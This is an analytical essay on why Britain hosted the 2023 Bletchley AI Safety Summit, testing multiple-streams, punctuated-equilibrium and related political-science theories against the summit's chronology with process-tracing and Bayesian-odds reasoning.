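# Why the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit happened: rival theories tested against the record

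## The summit, three facts to explain, and what counts as a prediction

The AI Safety Summit was an international conference on the risks of artificial intelligence. The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the estate in Milton Keynes where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War and ran some of the first electronic computers. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had announced it about five months earlier. The Bletchley summit, as most writers call it, was the first global summit on AI safety. It dealt mostly with "frontier AI", the government's term that year for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced then available. Both the United States and China sent delegations.

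Each of those features could have been different. Governments had discussed AI for years without calling a summit, the harms of AI go well beyond those of the most advanced models, and Britain could have invited only its allies. Political science has at least four families of theory that bear on such choices. Multiple streams theory, which John Kingdon set out in 1984, holds that new policy emerges when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics come together. Attention theories, including Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle and Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's punctuated equilibrium, start from the limits on how many problems a public or a government can attend to at once. Realist theories emphasise power and rivalry between states. A fourth family emphasises domestic politics, and therefore what a leader gains at home by acting abroad. Any of the four can be used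 to explain the summit in hindsight, but it is much harder to say which would have led an observer in 2022 to expect a summit like this one.

### Who came and what they agreed

About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society took part, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The confirmed attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance included the American and British developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the Chinese firms Alibaba and Tencent, and the United Nations. They also included research groups as different in outlook as the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development, and the AI Now Institute, which criticised the industry's influence on policy. US Vice President Kamala Harris, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam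 Altman, attended. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology.

The summit's main text was the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union endorsed on the first day. (Published counts run from 27 to 29, probably because some writers leave out the host and others add the EU.) In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories placed "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. They distinguished deliberate misuse from unintended failures of control, singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". An earlier paragraph covers fairness, bias, privacy and other present-day concerns. The signatories made soft commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop national policies suited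 to those risks, while accepting that countries' approaches might differ. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, reported for TIME from Bletchley that officials had not tried to agree on enforceable rules.

On the second day a smaller group reached an agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, which recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for national security, safety and societal risks. China, Alibaba and Tencent were not in this group. The agreement may have added little. Sunak had already announced in June that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain how the new commitment differed, or whether governments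 would see the models' internal weights or only be able to query them.

All the countries present, including China, also backed a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out its remit, which was to summarise existing research without making recommendations on policy or regulation. Britain launched its own AI Safety Institute, a public body to test advanced models. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months and France to host a full one in a year, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023).

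Participants also discussed stronger measures but put them off. Several wanted to give voluntary commitments a legal footing in due course. Some suggested that developers of certain models should have to prove them safe before deployment, and others that governments should test models early in training. The UK government's summary recorded these as matters for later sessions. The outcome was a meeting, a declaration, a research report and voluntary undertakings, so a theory that would have predicted binding international regulation in 2023 gets the case wrong, however well it explains the alarm.

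### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

The entries for 2022 and the spring of 2023 follow *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.
- March 2023: the British government published a white paper on AI regulation that put growth first and judged specific rules for large models premature. At about the same time the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4.
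- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
- 7 June 2023: Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety in the autumn.
- 24 August 2023: the government set the summit for November at Bletchley Park, in a release that Bletchley Park (2023) reproduced.
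- 4 September 2023: the government published five objectives for the summit.
- 25 September 2023: the government published its paper on the summit's scope, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023).
- 26 October 2023: Sunak gave a speech on the risks and benefits of AI and announced the AI Safety Institute.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report training runs and safety tests to the US government.
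- 1–2 November 2023: the summit met.

The announcement of 7 June came little more than two months after the white paper. In that time, the extinction statement appeared and Sunak met the heads of the three laboratories in Downing Street.

### Three contrasts

"Why did the summit happen?" is too broad a question to test theories with, since nearly every feature of the world in 2023 belongs somewhere in the answer. It is more useful to ask why something happened instead of a stated alternative, because the explanation must then include a factor that differs between the two. For example, Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were already warning in 2014 that AI might threaten humanity. Such warnings are surely part of the background, but they cannot by themselves explain why a summit came in 2023 and not before. A change in who gave them, or in who listened, might explain it.

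*Why 2023 and not 2019 or 2025?* A House of Lords committee proposed in 2018 that Britain hold a global AI summit by the end of 2019, so the earlier date is a real alternative. The later date represents the slower approach the government seemed to be taking in March 2023, when ministers planned to watch the technology and rely on existing regulators. ChatGPT's release matters, but because every government saw it, it does not explain by itself why Britain held a summit within a year.

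*Why did the summit focus on frontier risk and not AI harms in general?* British debate up to 2022 had focused on bias, opaque decisions and the effect of automation on jobs. Even in June 2023, the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* promised a discussion of the risks of AI "including frontier systems", which left room for many other risks. By late September the scope had narrowed. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* names two categories of risk as the focus, misuse (for example in biological or cyber-attacks) and loss of control over advanced systems. Other risks were not excluded entirely. The Declaration mentions bias and privacy, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told Perrigo that the scope appeared to have shifted late in the process to include nearer-term risks, which she welcomed. So the fact to explain is the host's choice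 of central focus, not the full range of topics the delegates discussed.

*Why did the summit include China rather than only allies?* An allies-only summit was also a real option. In its June announcement the UK government had stressed the importance of "likeminded allies", and in October 2022 the United States had barred China from buying the most advanced computing chips. China was not the only participant from outside the usual international groups. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, named nine countries at the summit that were not members of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. But China was the participant whose presence was contested and politically difficult. It endorsed the Declaration and the scientific report but had no part in the testing agreement, under which governments would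 work with others "with aligned interests". A good explanation should cover both China's inclusion and its limits.

The three facts came about at different times and perhaps for different reasons. Sunak had committed to a summit by 7 June, before the government published its scope, and a Chinese delegation depended on decisions in both Beijing and London. A theory may therefore explain one fact well and another badly, which a single verdict on "the explanation of Bletchley" would hide.

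### The standard for a prediction

Philosophers of science distinguish predicting a result from accommodating it, which means fitting a theory to a result already known. All four families of theories can accommodate the Bletchley summit. A theory should get credit for a prediction only if it meets three conditions.

The expectation must follow from the theory as it was written before 2023. General theories of politics do not mention chatbots, so applying them requires facts about the case. An observer may add anything that was public before the outcome in question, such as the release of ChatGPT, Britain's departure from the EU or the legal deadline for the next general election, but not a premise whose only support is that the summit took place. For example, it would be circular to infer that politics must have been favourable in June 2023 because the Prime Minister acted then.

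The expectation must also be specific enough to be proved wrong. "Policy will sooner or later change abruptly" is consistent with a summit in 2019, a summit in 2025, and probably no summit at all. "A government that has just settled its policy on an issue will reopen it within months if a prominent shock changes how people understand the issue" is more useful because it could have turned out false.

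Finally, rival theories must give less reason to expect the same thing. Nearly any theory of government would lead us to expect ministers to take some interest in a technology that reached 100 million monthly users within months. Their interest therefore does not help us choose between the theories, even if each one explicitly predicted it in advance. Writers on single cases skip this condition more often than the others, because it requires them to work out what a theory they do not favour would have implied.

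### Hoop tests, smoking guns and odds

Most of the evidence about Bletchley concerns the steps that led to it: who proposed what to whom, and in which month. Political scientists call the use of such evidence process tracing. The researcher asks what traces each explanation would have left in the sequence of events if it were true, then looks for them. Stephen Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, sorted these traces by how certain a theory makes them and how unique they are to that theory. A trace is unique if no rival theory would lead us to expect it. David Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, turned the resulting tests into a standard scheme.

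A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to stay in contention. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the night of the crime. If he was abroad, he is cleared, but his being in town is only weak evidence of guilt because several thousand other people were there too. In Kingdon's multiple-streams theory, proposals circulate among specialists well before a government adopts one. The theory would be in serious trouble if nobody had suggested an AI summit before the spring of 2023. Somebody suggested one in 2018, so the theory passes the test. This supports it only a little, because old proposals are also compatible with realism and theories of domestic politics.

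Passing a smoking-gun test, by contrast, strongly supports an explanation, while failing it counts only slightly against one. A domestic explanation would pass if a minute came to light, written before 7 June 2023, in which an adviser recommended the summit because it would help the Prime Minister at the next election. The lack of such a minute is only weak evidence against a domestic explanation, since advisers seldom write such things down and governments seldom publish them when they do.

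Behind both tests stands a rule of probability, which Andrew Bennett applied to process tracing in a 2015 appendix, *Disciplining Our Conjectures*. Take two rival explanations, A and B, and a piece of evidence E:

posterior odds of A against B = prior odds of A against B × P(E given A) ÷ P(E given B)

The prior odds are how much more credible A was than B before anyone looked at the evidence E, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. If the odds start even, and E has a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, the ratio is 3 and the odds become three to one in favour of A. Evidence that is equally probable under both has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it seems.

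Van Evera's tests then correspond to ranges on a single scale. The table illustrates their differences with invented probabilities and adds his two remaining types, the weak "straw in the wind" test and the rare "doubly decisive" test.

| Test | P(E given A) | P(E given B) | Ratio if E turns up | Ratio if E does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
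| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

In the hoop row, finding the evidence nearly doubles the odds on A, while failing to find it cuts them to a tenth of what they were. In the smoking-gun row, finding the evidence multiplies the odds by twenty, while failing to find it barely changes them. The last column applies only if the researcher looked where the evidence would have shown up, so an unopened archive doesn't count as a failure to find it.

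The same arithmetic shows why vague theories gain little support from being right. Suppose one theory implies only that a summit will happen in some year from 2019 to 2025, with each year equally likely. It gives 2023 a probability of one in seven. A second theory gives a probability of one half to the year after a shock such as ChatGPT, in this case 2023. When the summit happens in 2023, the likelihood ratio favours the second theory by 3.5 to 1, even though the first has not been contradicted. Had 2023 passed without a summit, the evidence would have favoured the first theory.

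Nobody can measure these probabilities for a political event, so a table of exact ratios for Bletchley would be spurious. The rule is useful mainly for its denominator, which is how likely the evidence would be if a rival theory were true. Frequent talk by Sunak about British leadership in AI, for example, would only weakly support the view that he sought prestige for Britain, because he would probably have talked about it nearly as much if he had been acting from fear of the technology or with an election in mind.

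### Limits of the evidence

Because there was only one Bletchley summit, nobody can check how often a given mix of alarm, ambition and rivalry leads to a summit. Tests of the rival theories must therefore rely mainly on evidence from within the case, with occasional comparisons to the summit that did not happen in 2019 and the ones that came after Bletchley.

Most of the people who know what happened had a stake in it. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, which closed the event, Sunak (2023) spoke of seizing the opportunities of AI while giving people "peace of mind". He would have had reason to say so on any of the four accounts, so the remark's likelihood ratio is close to 1. In its report to the UK Parliament, the government listed a "joint agreement" to test frontier models among the results and praised an "unprecedented range of attendees". Scholars are not entirely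 independent either. Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was on the list of confirmed attendees. Their work is careful, but memory and hindsight can make events seem neater than they were. They say the June announcement already set the summit for November at Bletchley Park, but the 7 June release promised only a summit in the UK "this autumn", and the government named the month and place in August. On questions of timing, documents from the week in question deserve more weight than later recollections.

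The record contains even less about motives. Ritchie and colleagues rely on press reports for what the heads of the laboratories told Sunak in May 2023 and for what his team thought about inviting China. Journalists who write about discussions inside government often depend on anonymous sources, who may want to claim credit, shift blame or put pressure on a colleague. Such reports are still evidence, but how much weight they deserve depends on whether the source would have told the same story if it were false. Two articles based on the same briefing count as one piece of evidence.

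The rule of odds also assumes that A and B compete, but theories of politics often address different questions. Attention theories mainly address when an issue rises on the political agenda, realism addresses whom a state will deal with and on what terms, and domestic politics may explain why a particular leader wanted to host. All of these could be true of the same summit. Two theories are rivals only when they imply different things about the same contrast. For example, one might tie the invitation to China to the balance of power, while another ties it to a prime minister's need for an event that looked global.

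## Multiple streams: problems, proposals and politics coming together

John Kingdon wanted to know why a government takes up an idea in one year and not another when specialists have discussed it for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he conducted about 240 interviews and studied documents, mostly on health and transport policy in Washington. He started from the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen described universities as places where problems, solutions and decisions arise more or less separately and come together partly by chance. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) lists the assumptions he shared with that model: people can describe any problem in more than one way, few problems reach the top of the agenda, and officials have so little time that they often choose before they know what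 they want.

AI in early 2023 suited this kind of theory because people could see the same chatbot as a threat to jobs, a copyright dispute, a commercial opportunity or an early sign of something that might kill everyone. Kingdon's followers call this ambiguity. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define it as there being more than one way to think about the same problem.

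### Three streams and a window

Kingdon's *problem stream* consists of conditions that policymakers have come to regard as problems. Many bad conditions are never seen that way. *From policy theory to application*, a draft guide for researchers by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes the usual ways a condition comes to be seen as a problem. An indicator may worsen, as when housing becomes less affordable, officials may learn that an existing programme is failing, or a focusing event may suddenly direct attention to the condition. Floods and financial crises are typical focusing events, but a politician's own illness or a symbol can have the same effect. Knut, a polar bear born in the Berlin Zoo, became a symbol of global warming. None of these defines the problem by itself. Someone, whom the literature calls a problem broker, has to persuade policymakers to see the condition in a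 certain way.

In the *policy stream*, civil servants, academics, consultants and interest groups work on proposals. Kingdon compared it to a primeval soup in which ideas float, combine and mutate. One person suggests an idea, others amend it, and over some years the specialists get used to it, a process he called "softening up". The proposals that survive are technically feasible, fit the specialists' values, have a tolerable cost and stand some chance of being accepted by decision-makers.

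The *political stream* consists of the government and legislature of the day, organised interests, and the national mood, which is what politicians believe a large part of the public thinks.

Kingdon treated the streams as largely independent, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) give two reasons. First, American government divided the labour, so a president might raise a problem while civil servants worked out possible solutions. Second, attention can shift to a new subject in a week, but a workable proposal takes years, so the proposal usually has to exist before the problem that draws attention to it. The theory therefore reverses the textbook order of policymaking, with people who favour a solution waiting for a problem to attach it to.

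Their chance comes when a *policy window* opens. A problem can open one, as can a political change such as an election, new ministers or a shift in the national mood. Interest groups generally cannot open one, because they spend most of their effort blocking or amending what is already on the agenda. Many windows are predictable. Michael Howlett's quantitative study of Canada, included in Cairney and Jones's review, found that windows following routine events such as elections were far more common than random ones.

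An open window leads to change only if someone joins the streams, which Kingdon called *coupling*. Policy entrepreneurs do this, putting time, energy, reputation or money into moving an issue up the agenda. They do better if they are persistent, well connected and good at negotiating, and if policymakers have some reason to listen to them. But Kingdon compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, because they cannot control the conditions they depend on.

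Policy windows close for several reasons. The participants may feel they have dealt with the issue, or they may fail to get a decision and turn to something else. The event that drew attention to the issue may drop out of the news, a sympathetic minister may leave office, or nobody may have a workable proposal ready. Cairney and Zahariadis note that most windows close before anyone can exploit them.

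### Turning a metaphor into hypotheses

So far this is more a description than a testable theory. In *Straightening the three streams*, Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015) tried to make it more precise. They argue that a condition is much more likely to get a policymaker's attention, and so to open a window, if it threatens his or her re-election. They also argue that the government and parliament matter most within the political stream because they decide whether to adopt a proposal. The public mood and interest groups act mainly by influencing them.

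The draft guide illustrates the re-election claim with Gerhard Schröder's first government in Germany. Schröder had promised to cut unemployment to a specific number, but his government took up the issue only six months before the next election. Statements by Peter Hartz, who chaired the commission behind the resulting reforms, suggest that the chancellor expected to lose if he did nothing. A researcher can test such a claim because they might have found no such statements, or found statements showing that he thought the election was safe.

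Herweg and colleagues' core hypothesis is that a subject becomes more likely to reach the agenda if a window opens, all the streams are ready, and an entrepreneur promotes it. The converse, which is just as important for testing, is that even with a window open, change is less likely if any stream is unready or nobody tries to join them. They consider the problem stream ready once an indicator, an event or feedback has drawn attention to a condition and a broker has framed it as a problem. The policy stream needs at least one proposal that meets the survival criteria. The political stream needs only a key policymaker, such as the responsible minister, who actively supports the proposal and is willing to assemble a majority for it.

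### Bletchley in three streams

Nearly all of the summit's chronology fits this scheme. In the problem stream, the release of ChatGPT drew attention to AI, and the open letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement of 30 May defined the problem as one of catastrophic risk. In the policy stream, the House of Lords committee's 2018 proposal was already available, and a summit would cost little and needed no legislation. The March white paper had put off rules for large models, so a measure short of regulation faced no competing proposal. The political stream contained a prime minister willing to act and companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement. Advisers and laboratory heads acted as policy entrepreneurs, and the coupling took place between late May and the announcement of 7 June. On this account, the summit's scope was narrow because the problem had been defined as catastrophic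 risk, and China was present because a risk of extinction concerns every country. The AI Safety Institute was a second proposal carried through the same window.

This account summarizes the events well and may be true, but it only fits the known facts, by assigning each to whichever stream suits the account best.

### What the theory implied beforehand

On the re-election hypothesis, an observer in December 2022 who knew both Kingdon's book and the 2015 article would have had only moderate grounds to expect a problem window in London. ChatGPT was attracting enormous attention, but it was a popular product and not a disaster. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, points out that the 2022 window opened before most of the truly harmful capabilities had appeared. It was also not obvious that a British government would lose votes by ignoring the dangers of advanced AI.

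Political windows opened too often to do much to explain why the summit happened in 2023. If a change of ministers is enough to open one, as the draft guide allows, Britain had at least four between the Lords report and ChatGPT: Boris Johnson's arrival in July 2019, the general election that December, and the arrivals of Liz Truss and Rishi Sunak in September and October 2022. The first three did not lead to a summit, and Sunak had been in office for more than seven months when he announced his.

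The theory implies that if a summit came at all, it should come within months of the surge in attention, before ministers moved on, and should use a proposal that specialists had already worked over. This favours 2023 over 2025, since a government that waited two years would probably have missed the window. A single recommendation in 2018 does not amount to softening up. The record should also show people taking up the idea, changing it and making it more acceptable in the years before the summit.

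Kingdon's theory does not imply that Britain would hold a summit. Most policy windows close unused, so the most likely outcome in any one country was no summit. If the theory is right, the difference between London and, for example, Paris should lie in the supply of ready proposals and in who had access to the leader. Researchers can use this to decide what to investigate, but an observer in 2022 could not have used it to make a forecast without already knowing who had that access.

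Kingdon's theory explains the *form* of the outcome somewhat better. It holds that proposals survive if they cost little and offend few people, so a meeting, a report and a new public body were better candidates than binding rules. Leicht's survey of AI policy after ChatGPT fits this expectation. Governments met much less resistance when they founded safety institutes than when they pursued comprehensive regulation, and California's proposed safety law, SB 1047, failed. However, this is weak evidence for Kingdon's theory in particular, because almost any theory of politics would predict cheap, voluntary measures before expensive, compulsory ones.

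The theory explains almost nothing about the summit's *scope*. It treats problems as matters of interpretation that brokers compete to define, but it has no rule for predicting which broker will win. If anything, its survival criteria favoured a different scope from the one Britain chose. British specialists had spent years on bias, opaque decisions and automation, so proposals on those subjects had been through far more softening than proposals on loss of control. A summit is also an unusually adaptable solution, since a government can attach one to any problem with an international side. The observer could therefore have known in advance that there would be an AI summit and still have known very little about its subject.

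A defender of the theory could reply that the coupling took place in two steps. Cairney and Jones mention several studies in which a government first adopted a vague solution and settled the details later, in a further round of coupling. Bletchley fits this pattern, since Sunak committed in June to hosting a summit and the government fixed its scope in September. But each round needs its own window and its own entrepreneur, and a scholar who may add rounds as needed can fit the theory to almost any sequence of decisions.

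The theory gives even less guidance on China. Kingdon studied how subjects reach a national agenda and how officials come to consider certain options, whereas a guest list is a detail within one option and depends on other governments. Of the 41 applications that Cairney and Jones examined, eight concerned international bodies, seven of them the European Union and one the United Nations. An observer who applied the survival criteria would probably have expected a meeting of allies, because it would have provoked fewer objections. Explaining why Beijing accepted would require a second set of streams for China. The theory has to be applied carefully there, because Xufeng Zhu's study of Chinese policy entrepreneurs found that technical infeasibility could contribute to change, which Cairney and Jones say almost contradicts a key aspect of the theory.

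### When the same companies work in every stream

The independence of the streams makes timing partly a matter of luck, and it is why the theory needs windows and entrepreneurs. Suppose, as an invented example, that each stream is ready in three months out of ten. If the streams are independent, all three are ready together with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, which is about one month in 37. If a single actor can make them ready at the same time, the figure could be as high as three months in ten. A summit would then be much closer to ordinary lobbying than to a lucky coincidence that somebody exploited.

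*Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) describes roughly the second world. It applies Kingdon's framework to generative AI and treats the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event that helped to concentrate power in the largest technology companies. It argues that these companies influence each stream and work across all of them, mainly in their own interest. It also adds a fourth stream, for technology, centred on what the companies build and why. A sequel, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026), presents the "super policy entrepreneur" as an ideal type, a simplified model against which to compare real firms. A super policy entrepreneur is active across streams, stages of policymaking and separate policy fields. The National University of Singapore feature *Big tech doesn't just build the tools* contrasts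 such firms with oil or pharmaceutical companies, which traditionally confine themselves to policy on their own industries.

Some of what happened in Britain fits this theory. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement that defined the problem, met the Prime Minister in the same month, and controlled the models his government wanted access to, so the same people were active in all three streams within a few weeks. Other facts fit less well. The pause letter came from a non-profit and asked for something the laboratories had commercial reasons to refuse, and a parliamentary committee had proposed a summit years before any of these companies had a chatbot business to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic were also young firms with large investors behind them, so a theory about established giants only partly covers them.

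Earlier research had already found overlap between streams. Scott Robinson and Warren Eller surveyed people involved in preventing violence in Texas schools and found the same participants in the problem and policy streams, which they took as evidence that the two were not separate there. *Interest groups in multiple streams* places organised interests in each stream, but distinguishes them from entrepreneurs because interest groups also work to prevent changes they dislike. A follower of Kingdon can accept much of this, since the same person can take part in two streams without one determining the other. It is harder to fit the theory to a case in which one actor creates the alarm, supplies the remedy and secures the politician's consent, because "coupling" would then be a name for that actor's success and would explain nothing further.

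Khanal and colleagues wrote after Bletchley, so their extension did not predict the summit, but it does suggest a test. If the companies brought the streams together, the definition of the problem, the choice of a summit and Sunak's interest should all trace back to the same few people in the same few weeks, whereas independent streams would have separate histories.

### Whether the theory can fail

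The most damaging complaint against multiple streams is that a scholar can find all three streams behind any event once it has happened. Something will have drawn attention to the subject, someone will have suggested a remedy, and at least one politician will have been in favour, since otherwise there would be nothing to explain. Paul Sabatier, a leading theorist of the policy process, objected in 2007 that the framework was hard to falsify because it lacked explicit hypotheses and had a fluid structure. Cairney (2018) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that the flexible metaphor scholars count as the theory's strength is really its weakness.

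Scholars' use of the theory supports the complaint. A 2016 review by Michael Jones and colleagues found that only 311 of 1,933 works citing the theory since 2000 applied it. Cairney and Jones report from this review that 34 per cent of the applications discussed all five main concepts (the three streams, the window and the entrepreneur), and that 39 of the 311 stated clear hypotheses. To judge the theory by its best work, Cairney and Jones then looked at 41 articles drawn mainly from a list by Nikolaos Zahariadis, one of its chief developers. Three of these articles tested hypotheses, and one of the three used the term "propositions", which Cairney and Jones found rather broad.

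These numbers reflect worse on the literature than on the theory, which could be testable even if few people test it. A summit that never took place shows the problem more clearly. If Britain had hosted one in 2019, the theory could easily have explained it. The Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, over the use of Facebook data in political campaigns, would be the focusing event, the Lords committee would have supplied the proposal, and a government leaving the European Union would have wanted an international role. No summit happened, although the three streams look about as favourable as they do for 2023.

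The theory's defenders recommend studying cases like this. Herweg and colleagues respond to the charge that the framework is a "deus ex machina", used to explain events after the fact, by saying that researchers should study windows that did not lead to policy change. Zohlnhöfer, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Change*, likewise argues that the framework gives reason to expect policy change from some developments and not from others. Zahariadis compared the privatisation of British Rail in 1993 with six earlier windows, four political and two caused by problems, that opened between 1974 and 1992, and found that the entrepreneur's position and strategy mattered a great deal and that coupling worked differently in the two kinds of window. Another study traced the failure of a national sales tax for education under President Nixon to the political stream.

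The reply is sound up to a point, because a scholar who can say which stream was unready in 2019, on evidence other than the lack of a summit, has explained something. But it has two weaknesses when applied to Bletchley. First, Herweg and colleagues concede that most studies treat the coupling itself as a black box and do not settle what an observer should see while it happens. Second, their criterion for the political stream poorly fits a decision that a prime minister can take alone. They count politics as ready if a key policymaker actively supports the proposal, which is a meaningful condition for a bill that needs a majority in Parliament. The summit needed no bill, so Sunak's active support was very nearly the decision itself. It can count as a cause only if there is evidence of his interest from well before June.

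The core hypothesis is only about what makes change more likely, so no single case could refute it outright. But it would count heavily against the hypothesis if Downing Street papers showed that officials devised the summit from scratch in the last weeks of May 2023, unaware of any earlier proposal and with nobody inside or outside government pressing one on them. The Lords recommendation would then be a coincidence. Nobody would have slowly prepared a solution or acted as its entrepreneur, and the surge of attention would have produced the policy directly. Such papers would be unsurprising if leaders call summits because they need something to announce, but if Kingdon's theory is right, they should hardly ever turn up.

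## Punctuated equilibrium and the issue-attention cycle

If officials devised the summit from scratch in May 2023, it would fit poorly with Kingdon's theory, in which specialists spend years preparing proposals. It would fit well with a theory that starts from the premise that attention is limited and doesn't require such preparation.

Two theories about sudden surges of interest are relevant to Bletchley. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed punctuated equilibrium to explain why policy stays much the same for years and then changes a great deal at once, while Anthony Downs developed the issue-attention cycle to explain why the public loses interest in problems that nobody has solved.

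### Policy monopolies and how they break

Baumgartner and Jones set out the theory of punctuated equilibrium in 1993 in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. The name comes from a disputed idea in biology, that species stay nearly unchanged for long periods and then change in bursts. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, trace the theory's psychology to Herbert Simon, who argued that people attend consciously to one thing at a time. Organisations can attend to a little more. A government can deal with thousands of subjects at once by leaving each to its own community of specialists, but its leaders can take up only one or a few.

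Baumgartner and Jones call one of these communities a *policy monopoly* when a single interest dominates it. A policy monopoly has an institution in charge of the subject and a supportive *policy image*, a mixture of fact and emotion simple enough to explain to the public. American policy on civilian nuclear power was a monopoly while people associated nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage.

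A policy monopoly dampens pressure for change and so keeps policy stable. Once its image is in dispute, politicians who had left the subject alone start to feel entitled to intervene, and the issue reaches political leaders. Each newcomer's interest then draws in others. In the late 1960s, as riots spread across American cities, newspaper coverage of crime, the share of people who named it the country's most important problem and the number of congressional hearings on it all rose together. Baumgartner and colleagues do not think anyone can tell which of the three was the primary cause. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

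People who want change also look for a favourable *venue*, meaning an institution with authority over the issue, such as a court, a committee or a state government. A group that loses in one venue can try another, but so can its opponents. Virginie Guiraudon found that immigrants' rights organisations won in European national courts, and that their opponents then went to the European Union and weakened those gains.

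A shift in attention can change policy without changing what anyone wants. Suppose a minister values both economic growth and public safety but usually thinks about AI in terms of growth. If something makes safety more prominent than growth, the minister may choose a different policy while valuing both as much as before. This is a plausible explanation for how the same government could publish a growth-first white paper in March 2023 and announce a safety summit in June.

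It is less clear that Britain had a policy monopoly to break. The white paper gave AI a supportive image, as a source of growth, and left existing regulators in charge, but this arrangement was still new when Sunak announced the summit. The theory grew out of subjects such as nuclear power, where the arrangement had been settled for years.

### Many tiny changes and a few enormous ones

*The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner 2005) generalized this account of particular subjects into a theory of how governments use information. Politicians receive far more information than they can use, and much of it is biased or uncertain. They ignore some of it and give other parts too much weight, so policy responds out of proportion to the information they receive.

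Baumgartner and colleagues distinguish two obstacles that produce this pattern. One is cognitive, because somebody has to notice a signal, decide what the problem is and think of a response. The other is institutional, because the rules for making laws and budgets mostly protect the status quo. Together these obstacles create *friction*, which holds policy still until there is enough pressure to overcome it, and then policy changes abruptly. If a government instead adjusted smoothly to many different streams of information, its policy changes would follow the normal, bell-shaped curve.

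Baumgartner and colleagues tested punctuated equilibrium using the inflation-adjusted budgets of 60 categories of American federal programmes from 1947 to 2003. They calculated the annual percentage change in each category and found far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more very large ones than in a normal distribution, a pattern that statisticians call *leptokurtic*.

Suppose, for example, that a budget rises or falls by 1 per cent in 49 years out of 50 and by 50 per cent in the remaining year. The standard deviation of these changes is about 7 per cent. If the changes followed a normal curve with the same standard deviation, the budget would change by more than 7 per cent in nearly a third of years, and a change of 50 per cent would be practically impossible.

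By 2006 researchers had found the same shape in American state and local budgets and in those of Britain, France, Germany, Denmark and Belgium. The pattern is also stronger where there is more friction, as the theory implies. In the United States, newspaper coverage, hearings and bill introductions follow a curve closer to normal than laws and budgets do. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compared the United States, Belgium and Denmark and found that friction increased at later stages of the policy process in all three.

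This is good evidence, and few theories of politics have anything comparable. The findings could have gone against the theory. Baumgartner and colleagues wrote that they would have to question whether it applied to budgets if large changes were missing from some periods or from some levels of government spending.

### A distribution is not a date

The success of the budget studies does not carry over to a single event. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 60 policy areas has a 5 per cent chance of a large change in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one large change somewhere in that year is

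1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

However, the chance of a sharp change in a given policy area in a given year is still 5 per cent. The chance of at least one in that area during the seven years from 2019 to 2025 is about 30 per cent. An observer in 2022 who accepted the theory could have been nearly certain that some British policy would change sharply in 2023, but would have had no reason to expect it to be AI policy.

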